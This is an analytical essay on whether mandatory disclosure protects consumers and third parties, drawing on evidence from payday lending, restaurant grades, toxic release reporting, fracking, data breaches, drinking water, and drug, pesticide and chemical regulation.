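Over the next four months, borrowers who saw the running total in dollars were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in a given pay cycle than customers who got the ordinary envelope. This 11% drop implies that about 48 in 100 borrowed instead of about 54. They also borrowed $55 less per pay cycle on average. The other two messages reduced borrowing by $38 and $28. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no effect.

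Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly than others. This is evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that disclosure mainly helps well-off, well-educated people, at least when the notice gives the cost already calculated in dollars.

The effect is worth having, since printing an envelope costs very little. But most people who would have borrowed still did, and Bertrand and Morse (2017) say they remain agnostic about whether better disclosure is enough. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed. A lender forced to print the message could change its fees, sales pitch or the timing of the envelope, much as the conflicted advisers changed their suggestions.

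### Restaurant grades and other successes

Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider make an exception for Los Angeles restaurants. Since 1998, restaurants there have displayed letter grades from county hygiene inspections in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example of a disclosure rule that made people safer.

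In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health result. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards with or without grades. Using better data, they found the same apparent benefit in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Their reanalysis does not overturn the finding that inspection scores rose, but the policy aimed to reduce illness, so nobody has shown that the grades were effective in the sense used in *Full Disclosure*.

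Requiring restaurants to post their grades does seem to improve hygiene scores. From 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to post theirs. A researcher who defends mandates in The Regulatory Review reports that only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and that 48% of the restaurants that declined had earned an A. Violations fell only slightly, whereas scores in Los Angeles County improved sharply after most of its cities made posting mandatory. The researcher admits that the comparison is loose because the two counties differ in many other ways.

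The same essay argues that disclosure can work even if customers ignore it, because managers dislike looking bad. After Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at poorly rated centres, although patient numbers did not change overall. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study that gives reason for caution about medical ratings in general. It found that hospital report cards made doctors reluctant to treat the sickest patients, which improved the doctors' figures but left those patients worse off.

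The clearest successes are simple disclosures that people see when they are choosing, and that they can act on by choosing something else. A restaurant grade is a single letter that customers see at the door, and they can usually eat somewhere else. The dollar message on the payday envelope came close, with one simple comparison on an object the borrower was already holding, but many payday borrowers cannot get a credit card, so their alternatives were poorer than the diner's. The software licence was long and hard to follow, even though switching to another product was often easy.

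### When the risk is hidden or inescapable

Restaurant grades address a hidden risk, since diners cannot see salmonella. They can do this because a trained inspector can see a dirty kitchen and the county can turn the findings into a letter grade. A public body does the measuring, as with the rollover ratings and Medicare's ratings of dialysis centres.

A grade is harder to design when a product can go wrong in many ways or when its dangers depend on how people use it. One figure is not enough even for mortgages. The standard annual rate lets a borrower compare two thirty-year fixed loans, but it does not help her choose between lower monthly payments and a shorter loan that costs less overall. Adding more figures would bring back the problem of overload. A simple grade would also give false reassurance about risks that nobody can yet measure reliably.

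The lack of an alternative is a more serious problem for disclosure. A person facing an unavoidable risk has, by definition, no safer option, and better wording cannot provide one. A critic of weak regulation in The Regulatory Review describes a car sale in which the dealer gives the buyer her new car before anyone has approved the loan. Once her old car is gone, the dealer can demand a more expensive loan. A notice warning of this would do little for a buyer who has no other way to get to work.

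Water suppliers are the best counterexample. Few households can switch to another supplier, yet after a law required utilities to report contaminants to their customers, large utilities reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%, according to the researcher who defends mandates. So disclosure can change a firm's conduct even when the people at risk cannot leave. But the violations were breaches of existing legal limits on what the water may contain. The reports put pressure on utilities to obey those limits, so this case is not evidence of what disclosure would have achieved without them.

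Labels on AI-generated text have two of the three features that helped restaurant grades. They are short, and readers see them with the text. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy question. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift or people's willingness to share the message, although more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

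The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than the payday study. Still, these participants noticed the disclosure and believed it, which software shoppers fail to do. The disclosure gave them little to act on, because readers cannot judge whether an argument is sound just from knowing that an AI wrote it. A grade for accuracy would be more useful, but somebody would first have to check the text.

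## Whether telling the public protects third parties

People who live beside a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it, so they cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. A report on the plant's pollution can still protect them if somebody with more influence acts on it. The harms covered by several American disclosure rules fell after firms started reporting. This is evidence against the assumption behind the argument against relying on disclosure, which is that nobody reliably acts on such reports.

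The pressure on a firm to improve may come from investors, neighbours, journalists, regulators, courts, or its own managers, who may see a total for the first time and decide that it is too high. The source of the pressure matters because a report that only helps a regulator enforce a conduct rule cannot replace that rule.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial chemical releases. Each year, plants that meet certain criteria must report how much of each listed chemical they released to air, water and land, and how much they sent away for disposal. The inventory does not limit these amounts. More than 21,000 plants reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI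 National Analysis*. They handled 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste and released or disposed of about a tenth of it.

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1995, and EPA reports a 54% fall over the last 25 years. These figures made the inventory famous, and Canada, Australia and Britain set up their own. But nobody kept comparable figures before the law, so researchers cannot tell how fast releases were already falling. Harrison and Antweiler (2001), in *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, also give reasons to doubt that the early reductions were as large as they looked.

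Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA was inspecting only about 3% of reports a year. A 1991 EPA study found that the three most common explanations for reported reductions were lower production, new estimation methods, and changes that created less waste. Harrison and Antweiler review a 1998 study by Natan and Miller, which found that more than half of the reported fall in production waste was not a real reduction. Some plants, for example, had reclassified waste into a category that they did not have to report.

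Later totals depend heavily on a few industries. EPA (2024) found that metal mines contributed most to the decline in releases up to 2022, by disposing of less waste on land, and that power plants drove the fall in air releases. American power companies were replacing coal with gas in those years and would probably have done so without an inventory.

A firm can also improve its total without reducing the danger. The headline figure counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a firm that wants a better figure has reason to cut whichever chemical is cheapest to reduce. It might switch to a chemical that is not on the list, and only chemical approval laws can require anyone to test the replacement first. It can also move the waste off site. Khanna and colleagues, in another study that Harrison and Antweiler review, found that firms whose share prices had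 fallen released less on site but sent more waste elsewhere, so their total did not fall. That waste may end up in a landfill near people who have never heard of the plant.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with readings from EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitor readings did not always fall by a similar amount. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 is the least common. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that some plants reported inaccurately.

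Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters found figures in the inventory that seemed to show dangerous emissions but had led to no public outcry or enforcement action. The figures turned out to be wrong. They had been publicly available on EPA's website, so the episode also suggests that a false alarm, and perhaps a true one, can go unnoticed.

Neighbours cannot work out how much of a pollutant they are breathing from a plant's annual emissions in pounds, even if the reported total is accurate. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, measured ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, at three residential sites in the Texas towns of Port Neches and Groves. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. EPA's upper limit for acceptable risk, one extra cancer per 10,000 people exposed over a lifetime, corresponds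 to 11 parts per trillion, but five days of sampling cannot establish anyone's lifetime exposure.

### Investors

EPA published the first inventory data in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures, and that the reporting firms' shares lost an average of 0.3% that day, or $4.1 million per firm. The loss was smaller for firms that investors already had reason to consider polluters. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

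A fall of 0.3% is small, since many shares move more than that on an ordinary day. The later cuts are more impressive, but the fall in share price may not have caused them. The firms that surprised investors most may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate.

It is also unclear why a shareholder who lives far from the plant would care about its emissions. Some investors may object to pollution on principle, while others may expect the report to lead to lawsuits, clean-up costs or new regulation. If they are reacting to those threats, disclosure works only because the threats exist. Harrison and Antweiler cite a finding that firms' shares lost value when they announced spending on pollution control, which is hard to explain if investors were rewarding cleanliness for its own sake.

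Mining is a better test of whether investors can make firms safer. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires listed companies that own mines to list their mines' injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate report whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which marks a particularly serious breach. The federal mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so a study of the rule can isolate the effect of putting public information where investors will see it.

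Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises that study, in which Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines owned by companies subject to the rule with other mines. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company reported an imminent danger order in a filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, and the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies improved safety by working more slowly or carefully.

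Miners are third parties because they neither buy nor use the coal, although employees can put more pressure on a company than neighbours can. The mining companies' filings seem to have protected miners by drawing investors' attention to breaches of federal safety standards. The companies would have had far less to disclose without inspectors to find those breaches.

### Neighbours and the press

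The strongest evidence that disclosure can work without strict regulation comes from fracking, which forces fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas. Fracking also brings large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater to the surface. Federal law regulates fracking only lightly, but from around 2010 many states required operators to disclose where each new well was, who ran it and which chemicals they had used.

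Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied how fracking disclosure rules affected rivers and streams. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements taken between 2006 and 2019. Four salts are common in fracking wastewater, so a rise in their concentration is a sign of contamination. Because states introduced their rules at different times, the researchers could compare changes in watersheds with fracking to changes in nearby watersheds without it. They did not have to rely on operators' own figures, which studies of the Toxics Release Inventory usually do.

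Concentrations of the four salts fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Salt levels spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces much of its wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks became less likely, while wells produced as much as before. Watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover, showed no significant fall in salt. Adjusting for other new rules on drilling and wastewater did not change the conclusions.

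Local pressure seems to have caused the improvement in water quality. After the rules took effect, newspapers ran more stories about fracking's environmental effects, protests became more common and anti-fracking groups gained volunteers. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. These counties may differ from others in ways the study could not measure, but it is hard to think of a difference that would also explain the timing of the improvement.

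This is good evidence that some people act for third parties, but weaker evidence that they do so dependably, because the benefit was smaller in places without a newspaper or an organised group. Operators also had reason to fear that public anger would lead to a ban, so the threat of a conduct rule may have added to the pressure on them.

Relying on local pressure could also shift pollution towards people less able to exert it. Studies of the Toxics Release Inventory disagree about whether a neighbourhood's wealth or race affects how much its pollution falls. In later work, Hamilton found that property values, education and race had no significant effect, but that plants made larger cuts where more residents voted.

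Neighbours can also respond by moving away, but disclosure can leave homeowners with less money to do so. In 1998 EPA extended the Toxics Release Inventory to several heavily polluting industries, whose first figures came out in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found that house prices near the most toxic plants then fell. The lower price compensates buyers for the pollution, but the loss falls on owners who have already been exposed to it.

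### Regulators and courts

Officials may read disclosures more consistently than journalists do. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui studied American oil refineries and concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect. State and local governments' use of the data was the most likely way it reduced releases.

Canada's experience is similar. Harrison and Antweiler found that releases reported to the Canadian inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. Nearly all of this came from an 85% cut in releases to surface water, while releases to air rose by 13% and underground injection by 77%. They traced most of the reductions to ordinary regulation. Anyone who looks only at the falling total may therefore credit disclosure with reductions that conduct rules achieved.

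Courts can help too. Harrison and Antweiler cite an American study that found state laws giving citizens a right to sue were among the strongest influences on how much a state's releases fell.

A data breach can harm people who never dealt with the firm that lost their details. Credit bureaus, for example, keep files on people who are not their customers. By the end of 2009, 45 American states required firms to notify people whose personal information had been lost or stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different dates on which these laws took effect to compare identity theft complaints to the FTC across states from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The data are imperfect because victims report the crimes themselves and often do not know how the thief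 got their details.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who receive a notice can close accounts or freeze their credit records, and firms may improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending one. The second explanation would be more persuasive if customers left firms after a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for this at Home Depot, a hardware chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. A journalist revealed the theft before the company seemed to know about it, so a duty to disclose would not have produced an earlier warning.

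Hydari and colleagues compared 188 stores that had a competitor within three miles with 114 that did not, on the theory that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go. They found no measurable difference in sales. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15% drop, but they estimated visits more precisely, and those probably fell by no more than about 5%.

Official attention seems to matter more than public notice. Aniket Kesari's study of data breach laws, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that the basic duty to notify had only a small effect. Requiring firms to notify state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4%. This may be because people who receive many notices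 about harmless breaches stop reacting to serious ones, or because the extra notices led more victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored.

### Managers and their own figures

A report might improve safety even if nobody outside the firm reads it, because someone inside has to compile it. The Regulatory Review recounts that some large companies promised to cut their toxic pollution by as much as 90% before they had filed their first reports. Compiling the reports may have prompted these promises, though fear of the public's reaction could also explain them.

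Drinking water provides better evidence of how managers respond to disclosure, because the public has so little power over water companies. Since 1998, American utilities have had to prepare an annual report for customers that lists any violations of water standards. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report to them, those with 501 to 9,999 can publish it in a local newspaper, and smaller ones need only supply it on request. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 Massachusetts systems from 1990 to 2003 and attributed a 30% to 44% drop in large utilities' violations to the duty to mail the report.

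Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, ran a similar test on 46,900 systems across the country. They matched each utility large enough to face a requirement with a similar but smaller exempt one, and compared how their violations changed from 1998. Utilities that had to publish a report committed about 0.04 fewer health violations a year, or roughly a third fewer. The effect lasted for all four years they could observe. Posting the report made no consistent difference beyond publishing it, so the reduction in Massachusetts may have come from having to report at all.

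Baker and colleagues think utilities most likely learned to run their systems better. Fear of losing sales is an unlikely explanation because people drink only a small fraction of the water they use, and utilities would have lost little even if every customer had bought bottled water. If political pressure had been the cause, the improvement would probably have varied with customers' income, education or party, but it did not do so consistently. The utilities already knew about their violations, since they had been reporting them to regulators for years, but they may have started paying more attention to preventing them.

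This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination and had no data on what the utilities changed. Managers who dislike publishing bad news would produce the same pattern even if they learned nothing. The result also depends on larger utilities. When the researchers excluded those with more than 10,000 customers and adjusted more flexibly for size, they could no longer detect an effect. And some utilities have responded to regulation by choosing their samples to avoid finding violations, which reduces recorded violations without making the water safer.

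### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the person who sues keeps a quarter of the penalty.

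Some firms changed their products to avoid a Proposition 65 warning. Gillette removed trichloroethylene, a suspected carcinogen, from its Liquid Paper correction fluid. In 2012 Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their caramel colouring made differently to reduce a chemical called 4-MEI, so that their drinks would not need a cancer warning. There is little sign that shoppers in general avoid products with these warnings, but the companies acted before customers could respond. The changes protected people who never read labels, as well as anyone sitting near a person using correction fluid.

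In these cases, the law worked much like a conduct rule. California does not require a warning if exposure is low enough, and it had set the level for 4-MEI at 29 micrograms a day. The drinks companies therefore had a numerical target, a legal penalty for missing it without a warning, and a way to meet it without ruining the product.

Where a firm cannot cheaply remove the chemical, or is unsure how much is present, the easiest response is to put up a sign. The law penalises missing warnings but not unnecessary ones, so signs have spread to car parks, hotels and Disneyland. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when the beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year because it concluded that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk. Warnings on so many things do not help people decide which to avoid. They also weaken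 the incentive to reformulate, since a firm has less to fear from a sign that all its competitors display.

### What outsiders need before they can apply pressure

The successful disclosures gave outsiders something to count and usually had some legal force behind them.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could count | People at risk | Law in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical per plant | Neighbours | Pollution rules and lawsuits |
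| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Miners | Federal safety standards |
| Fracking | Wells per operator and the chemicals used in each | Local residents | Limited rules and the threat of bans |
| Drinking water | Violations per utility | Households | Limits on contaminants |
| Data breaches | Breaches and records lost | People in the records | Penalties and lawsuits |

Most of these disclosures also let people compare one firm with another, and a firm with its own past. A newspaper can rank plants each year only if they all report the same things in the same way. Someone also has to keep publishing the figures. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that this year's EPA estimates of cancer risk are missing, after communities had relied on the estimates for decades to hold polluters accountable.

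Disclosure is more likely to protect third parties who know they are at risk, because they have the most reason to organise. They do not always need to prove which firm harmed them. Residents in the fracking study could rarely trace salt in a stream to one operator, but they knew who was drilling nearby.

The public has much less evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and another has a 1-in-100 chance. The safer firm has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the more dangerous firm has a 90% chance. Ten clean annual reports would therefore do little to help an investor or a journalist tell which firm is more dangerous.

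If a disaster could happen anywhere, people may not know that they are its likely victims. Investors have reason to care, but only up to the value of their shares. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion, while its shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is at most $100 million. Regulators can still set limits, but they cannot base them on past accidents.

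Firms could report warning signs instead, as mining companies do when they disclose an imminent danger order before anyone is hurt. This works in mining because inspectors have seen many accidents and know what tends to come before them. With a new kind of disaster, nobody can be sure that the reported events are the ones that would come before it. The same uncertainty applies to the AI incident reports that some states now require to help prevent such disasters.

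Counting the wrong events can give false reassurance even in an old industry. In April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. The rig exploded that evening, killing eleven people. The injury record showed how well the crew avoided everyday accidents, but it was little evidence of whether they could keep control of the well.

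## Medicines, pesticides and chemicals: from labels to approval

Under a disclosure rule, a firm can report only the risks it knows about. Inspectors check mines for safety breaches whether or not the owners do, but nobody may have tested whether a new medicine or solvent is poisonous. Its maker can then answer every question truthfully without revealing the danger. A duty to report can even discourage a firm from testing, just as it gives a home seller a reason not to test for radon.

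The Toxics Release Inventory and Proposition 65 start from official lists of chemicals already found to be harmful. Getting evidence of harm in the first place is harder. American laws on medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals all relied at first on labels or reports, and Congress later gave officials more power to keep products off the market. It did so partly because firms did not know the dangers or did not report them, and partly because the people at risk were not the ones reading the label.

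### Medicines

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly regulated labels. A medicine's label had to state how much it contained of certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, and could not include anything false or misleading. Sellers did not have to list other ingredients or test the medicine before selling it.

The ban on false labels soon proved weaker than it looked. The government prosecuted a man named Johnson for selling a cancer treatment that, it said, he knew was worthless. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about what a medicine was, not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims about cures the following year, but prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy was therefore safe and had little reason to run a test that might change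 his mind.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that other firms sold as tablets and powder. Its chemist had found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, because no law required such a test. More than a hundred people died, many of them children.

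The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors to recover the medicine, but it could legally seize the product only because the name was misleading. Massengill had called it Elixir Sulfanilamide, and "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a solution, FDA would have had no case, even though the medicine had killed people. Even a full list of ingredients might not have saved many patients, since few would have known what diethylene glycol does to the kidneys.

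Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a manufacturer to send FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If FDA did not object within 60 days, sales could normally begin. In 1960, an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. While she waited for better data, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed an estimated 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States, where the firm had only given it to doctors as an experimental drug.

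No disclosure rule would have made the American firm reveal the birth defects in 1960, because it did not know about them. Kelsey did not know about them either, but she kept the drug off the market because the law let her delay approval when evidence was missing.

The 1962 amendments made premarket approval the normal rule for drugs. Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a public authority accepts the evidence of its safety. A company now needed FDA's positive approval, and it had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug was both safe and effective. Congress also applied the new test of effectiveness to drugs that had come onto the market since 1938. By 1984, officials had reviewed 3,443 products and rejected 1,051 of them as ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades without noticing that they didn't work, as one would expect of a credence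 good.

A duty to test would not have been enough if companies could choose which results to reveal. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues showed this in 2008 by comparing FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of them were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but FDA had judged only 51% positive. FDA had the unfavorable results because companies seeking approval had to submit them.

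### Pesticides

A farmer can usually tell whether an insecticide works. Harm was a harder problem, because much of it fell on people and animals other than the buyer. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 was mainly a labelling and registration law. It required manufacturers to register their products with the Department of Agriculture and print directions and warnings on the container. Until 1964 the department could not refuse registration; if it objected, a company could insist on registration "under protest" and start selling.

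The pesticide label was written for the farmer, who gained from a larger harvest. Fruit pickers who entered the field after spraying had often never seen the container, and many could not read English. Neighbours could do little about spray that drifted over the fence. Pickers and neighbours bore the harm however well informed the buyer was, like the strangers in the earlier $10 example.

DDT, the best-known insecticide of the period, was not especially poisonous to the person spraying it, but it persisted in soil and water, built up in predators, and thinned the eggshells of eagles, falcons and pelicans. Following the directions on the label did not keep it out of the environment. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the damage to wide public attention in 1962. When EPA cancelled most uses of DDT ten years later, it was still working under a labelling law and, like the FDA inspectors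 in 1937, had to treat a dangerous product as a labelling violation. Its formal ground was that DDT was misbranded because no directions could prevent injury to wildlife.

Congress changed the test later in 1972. EPA could now register a pesticide only if its normal use would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which the law defined to include risks to people. Officials had to weigh those risks against the pesticide's economic and social benefits, and the manufacturer had to supply the data. So the buyer's willingness to accept the risk was no longer decisive, and officials had to consider harm to farmworkers and wildlife.

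The amendments kept the label but made it illegal to use a pesticide in a way that contradicts it, in effect turning a disclosure to users into a rule for their conduct. For example, an instruction to keep workers out of a sprayed field for two days became legally binding on the farmer.

### Industrial chemicals and the missing data

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to regulate chemicals that other laws did not cover. The act let roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without testing. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it and send whatever safety data it had, but it did not have to test the chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that about 15% of these notices contained health or safety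 test data.

EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which often required test results. In 1998 the agency looked for public basic toxicity data on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found none for 43% and a complete set for only 7%.

TSCA did contain a strong disclosure rule. Any company that obtains information suggesting that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately. But this duty gives companies little reason to look for such information. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. Running the test would then cost the company $6 million on average. Even a heavy fine for hiding the result wouldn't persuade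 the company to test, because it can avoid the fine by not testing. Fear of lawsuits might persuade it, but that incentive is weak if the harm is a cancer that appears decades later and has many possible causes.

DuPont did not report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical that barely breaks down in nature. The company used it for decades to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to EPA, blood tests in 1981 showed that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and by 1991 DuPont knew that a public water supply near the plant contained the chemical at levels above the company's own guideline. EPA learned of this only in 2001, when the lawyer Robert Bilott sent it documents that he had used the courts to obtain from DuPont. Bilott represented a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill.

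DuPont settled with EPA in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. This was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had obtained at the time, but it was less than 0.1 per cent of the company's annual sales. Evidence about the health effects came mostly from a separate settlement with local residents, which paid for a study of about 69,000 people. The scientists found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2024 EPA listed PFOA as a hazardous substance, which requires companies to report certain releases and can make them pay for cleanup. A federal appeals court upheld the listing in August 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*.

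The case complicates both sides of the argument about disclosure. The duty to report failed for twenty years, and people who drank the water could not have detected the chemical. But court-ordered disclosure eventually worked where voluntary reporting had not, leading to compensation and regulation. That disclosure depended on a farmer with visibly sick animals and a lawyer prepared to spend years on the case.

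### The asbestos defeat and the reforms that followed

EPA's attempt to ban asbestos largely failed in court, even though the agency had spent ten years assembling evidence that asbestos causes cancer. In 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule. TSCA told EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, and the court said EPA should have examined the statute's milder options, including warning labels, before choosing a ban. The court also objected to the cost to companies, which for three groups of products would have been $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years.

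Officials will seldom impose a ban if they must first show that a warning would not be enough. EPA did not use the same power to restrict another existing chemical until 2019, when it banned consumer paint strippers containing methylene chloride.

The European Union went further in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, which is based on the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical each year must register it and supply information on its hazards, and larger quantities require more tests. In the example above, a company that skipped the $1 million test would lose the right to sell, so staying ignorant would no longer be cheaper.

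Companies must register chemicals under REACH, but the European Chemicals Agency does not approve them at registration. It checks that each file is complete, examines only some files closely, and does not certify that a chemical is safe. Most registered chemicals stay on sale unless the authorities restrict them separately. A defender of disclosure could reasonably say that this is the right fix for the first of the four conditions, since firms must investigate their chemicals and report what they find but are otherwise left free. The weakness of this approach is that companies commission the tests and write up the results themselves, and the agency has repeatedly found important information missing from the files it has examined.

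Congress reformed TSCA in 2016. The Second Circuit's *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021), a ruling on the paint stripper ban, sets out the main changes for existing chemicals. EPA now has to evaluate a minimum number of them by fixed deadlines. It must decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If it is, EPA must regulate the chemical until it "no longer presents such risk". EPA must still consider costs when choosing how to regulate, but it no longer has to pick the least burdensome method. For new chemicals, the reform requires EPA to decide on safety before production starts. A company therefore cannot begin production just because EPA's review time has run out, but an existing chemical stays on the market until EPA has justified restricting it.

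### Methylene chloride from warning to ban

Methylene chloride's history is almost the reverse of thalidomide's, because experts knew how it killed people long before the label mentioned it. Doctors tried it as an anaesthetic in the 1800s but gave it up because the dose that put a patient to sleep was too close to the dose that killed. *Assessment of Methylene Chloride–Related Fatalities in the United States, 1980-2018* (Hoang, Fagan and colleagues, 2021) also describes a man who was treated twice for heart attacks after using a paint stripper. Neither he nor his doctors knew that the solvent could harm the heart, and he died after using it a third time. A medical journal reported the case in 1976.

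In 1987, CPSC required such products to carry a warning about cancer. The warning did not have to mention that the vapour could kill someone within hours, although medical reports had already called for this. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with the labelling rule and still leave out the most urgent danger.

Hoang and colleagues searched medical, government and newspaper records and found 85 accidental deaths from the solvent between 1980 and 2018. Deaths averaged 2.3 a year before 2000 and 2.1 a year afterwards. They conclude that prevention should rely on safer substitutes, not on warnings or protective equipment. The flat trend shows that decades of labelling had not solved the problem. But it is little evidence of what a better label could have achieved, because the prominent warning of sudden death came only a year before the consumer ban. Reports of non-fatal poisonings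 fell from 1,701 in 1995 to about 408 a year after 2010. Nobody knows how much of that was due to labels, new workplace rules or people using less of the solvent.

Conduct rules did not stop the deaths either. Seventy-four of the 85 people died at work, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited exposure since 1971. In 1997 it tightened the limit and required employers to provide proper respirators when exposure exceeded it. Of the 36 dead workers whose records mention breathing equipment, 20 had no respirator and 16 had an inadequate one. After 2000, a growing share of those who died were refinishing bathtubs, often for small contractors. These jobs are much harder to inspect than factories because one person may finish the work in an afternoon.

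One of these men died in 2015 at the age of 30. A month earlier he had passed out while stripping another bath, and his employer had found and revived him. The employer later said that he had given the man a fan and a respirator, for which the man was expected to pay. Neither was in the bathroom or in his car when he died. OSHA fined the employer $25,200. A better label could have told him little about the danger that he had not already experienced. He needed equipment, a different product or the power to refuse the job.

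EPA opened an investigation into the solvent in 1985 but did little until 2012, when federal health officials reported thirteen deaths among bathtub refinishers. According to the Second Circuit, EPA rejected labels in 2017 because users would have to understand and act on "extremely complex" information. The agency proposed to ban the paint strippers for consumers and for most commercial users. But the final 2019 rule covered only consumers, who accounted for 11 of the deaths that Hoang and colleagues found.

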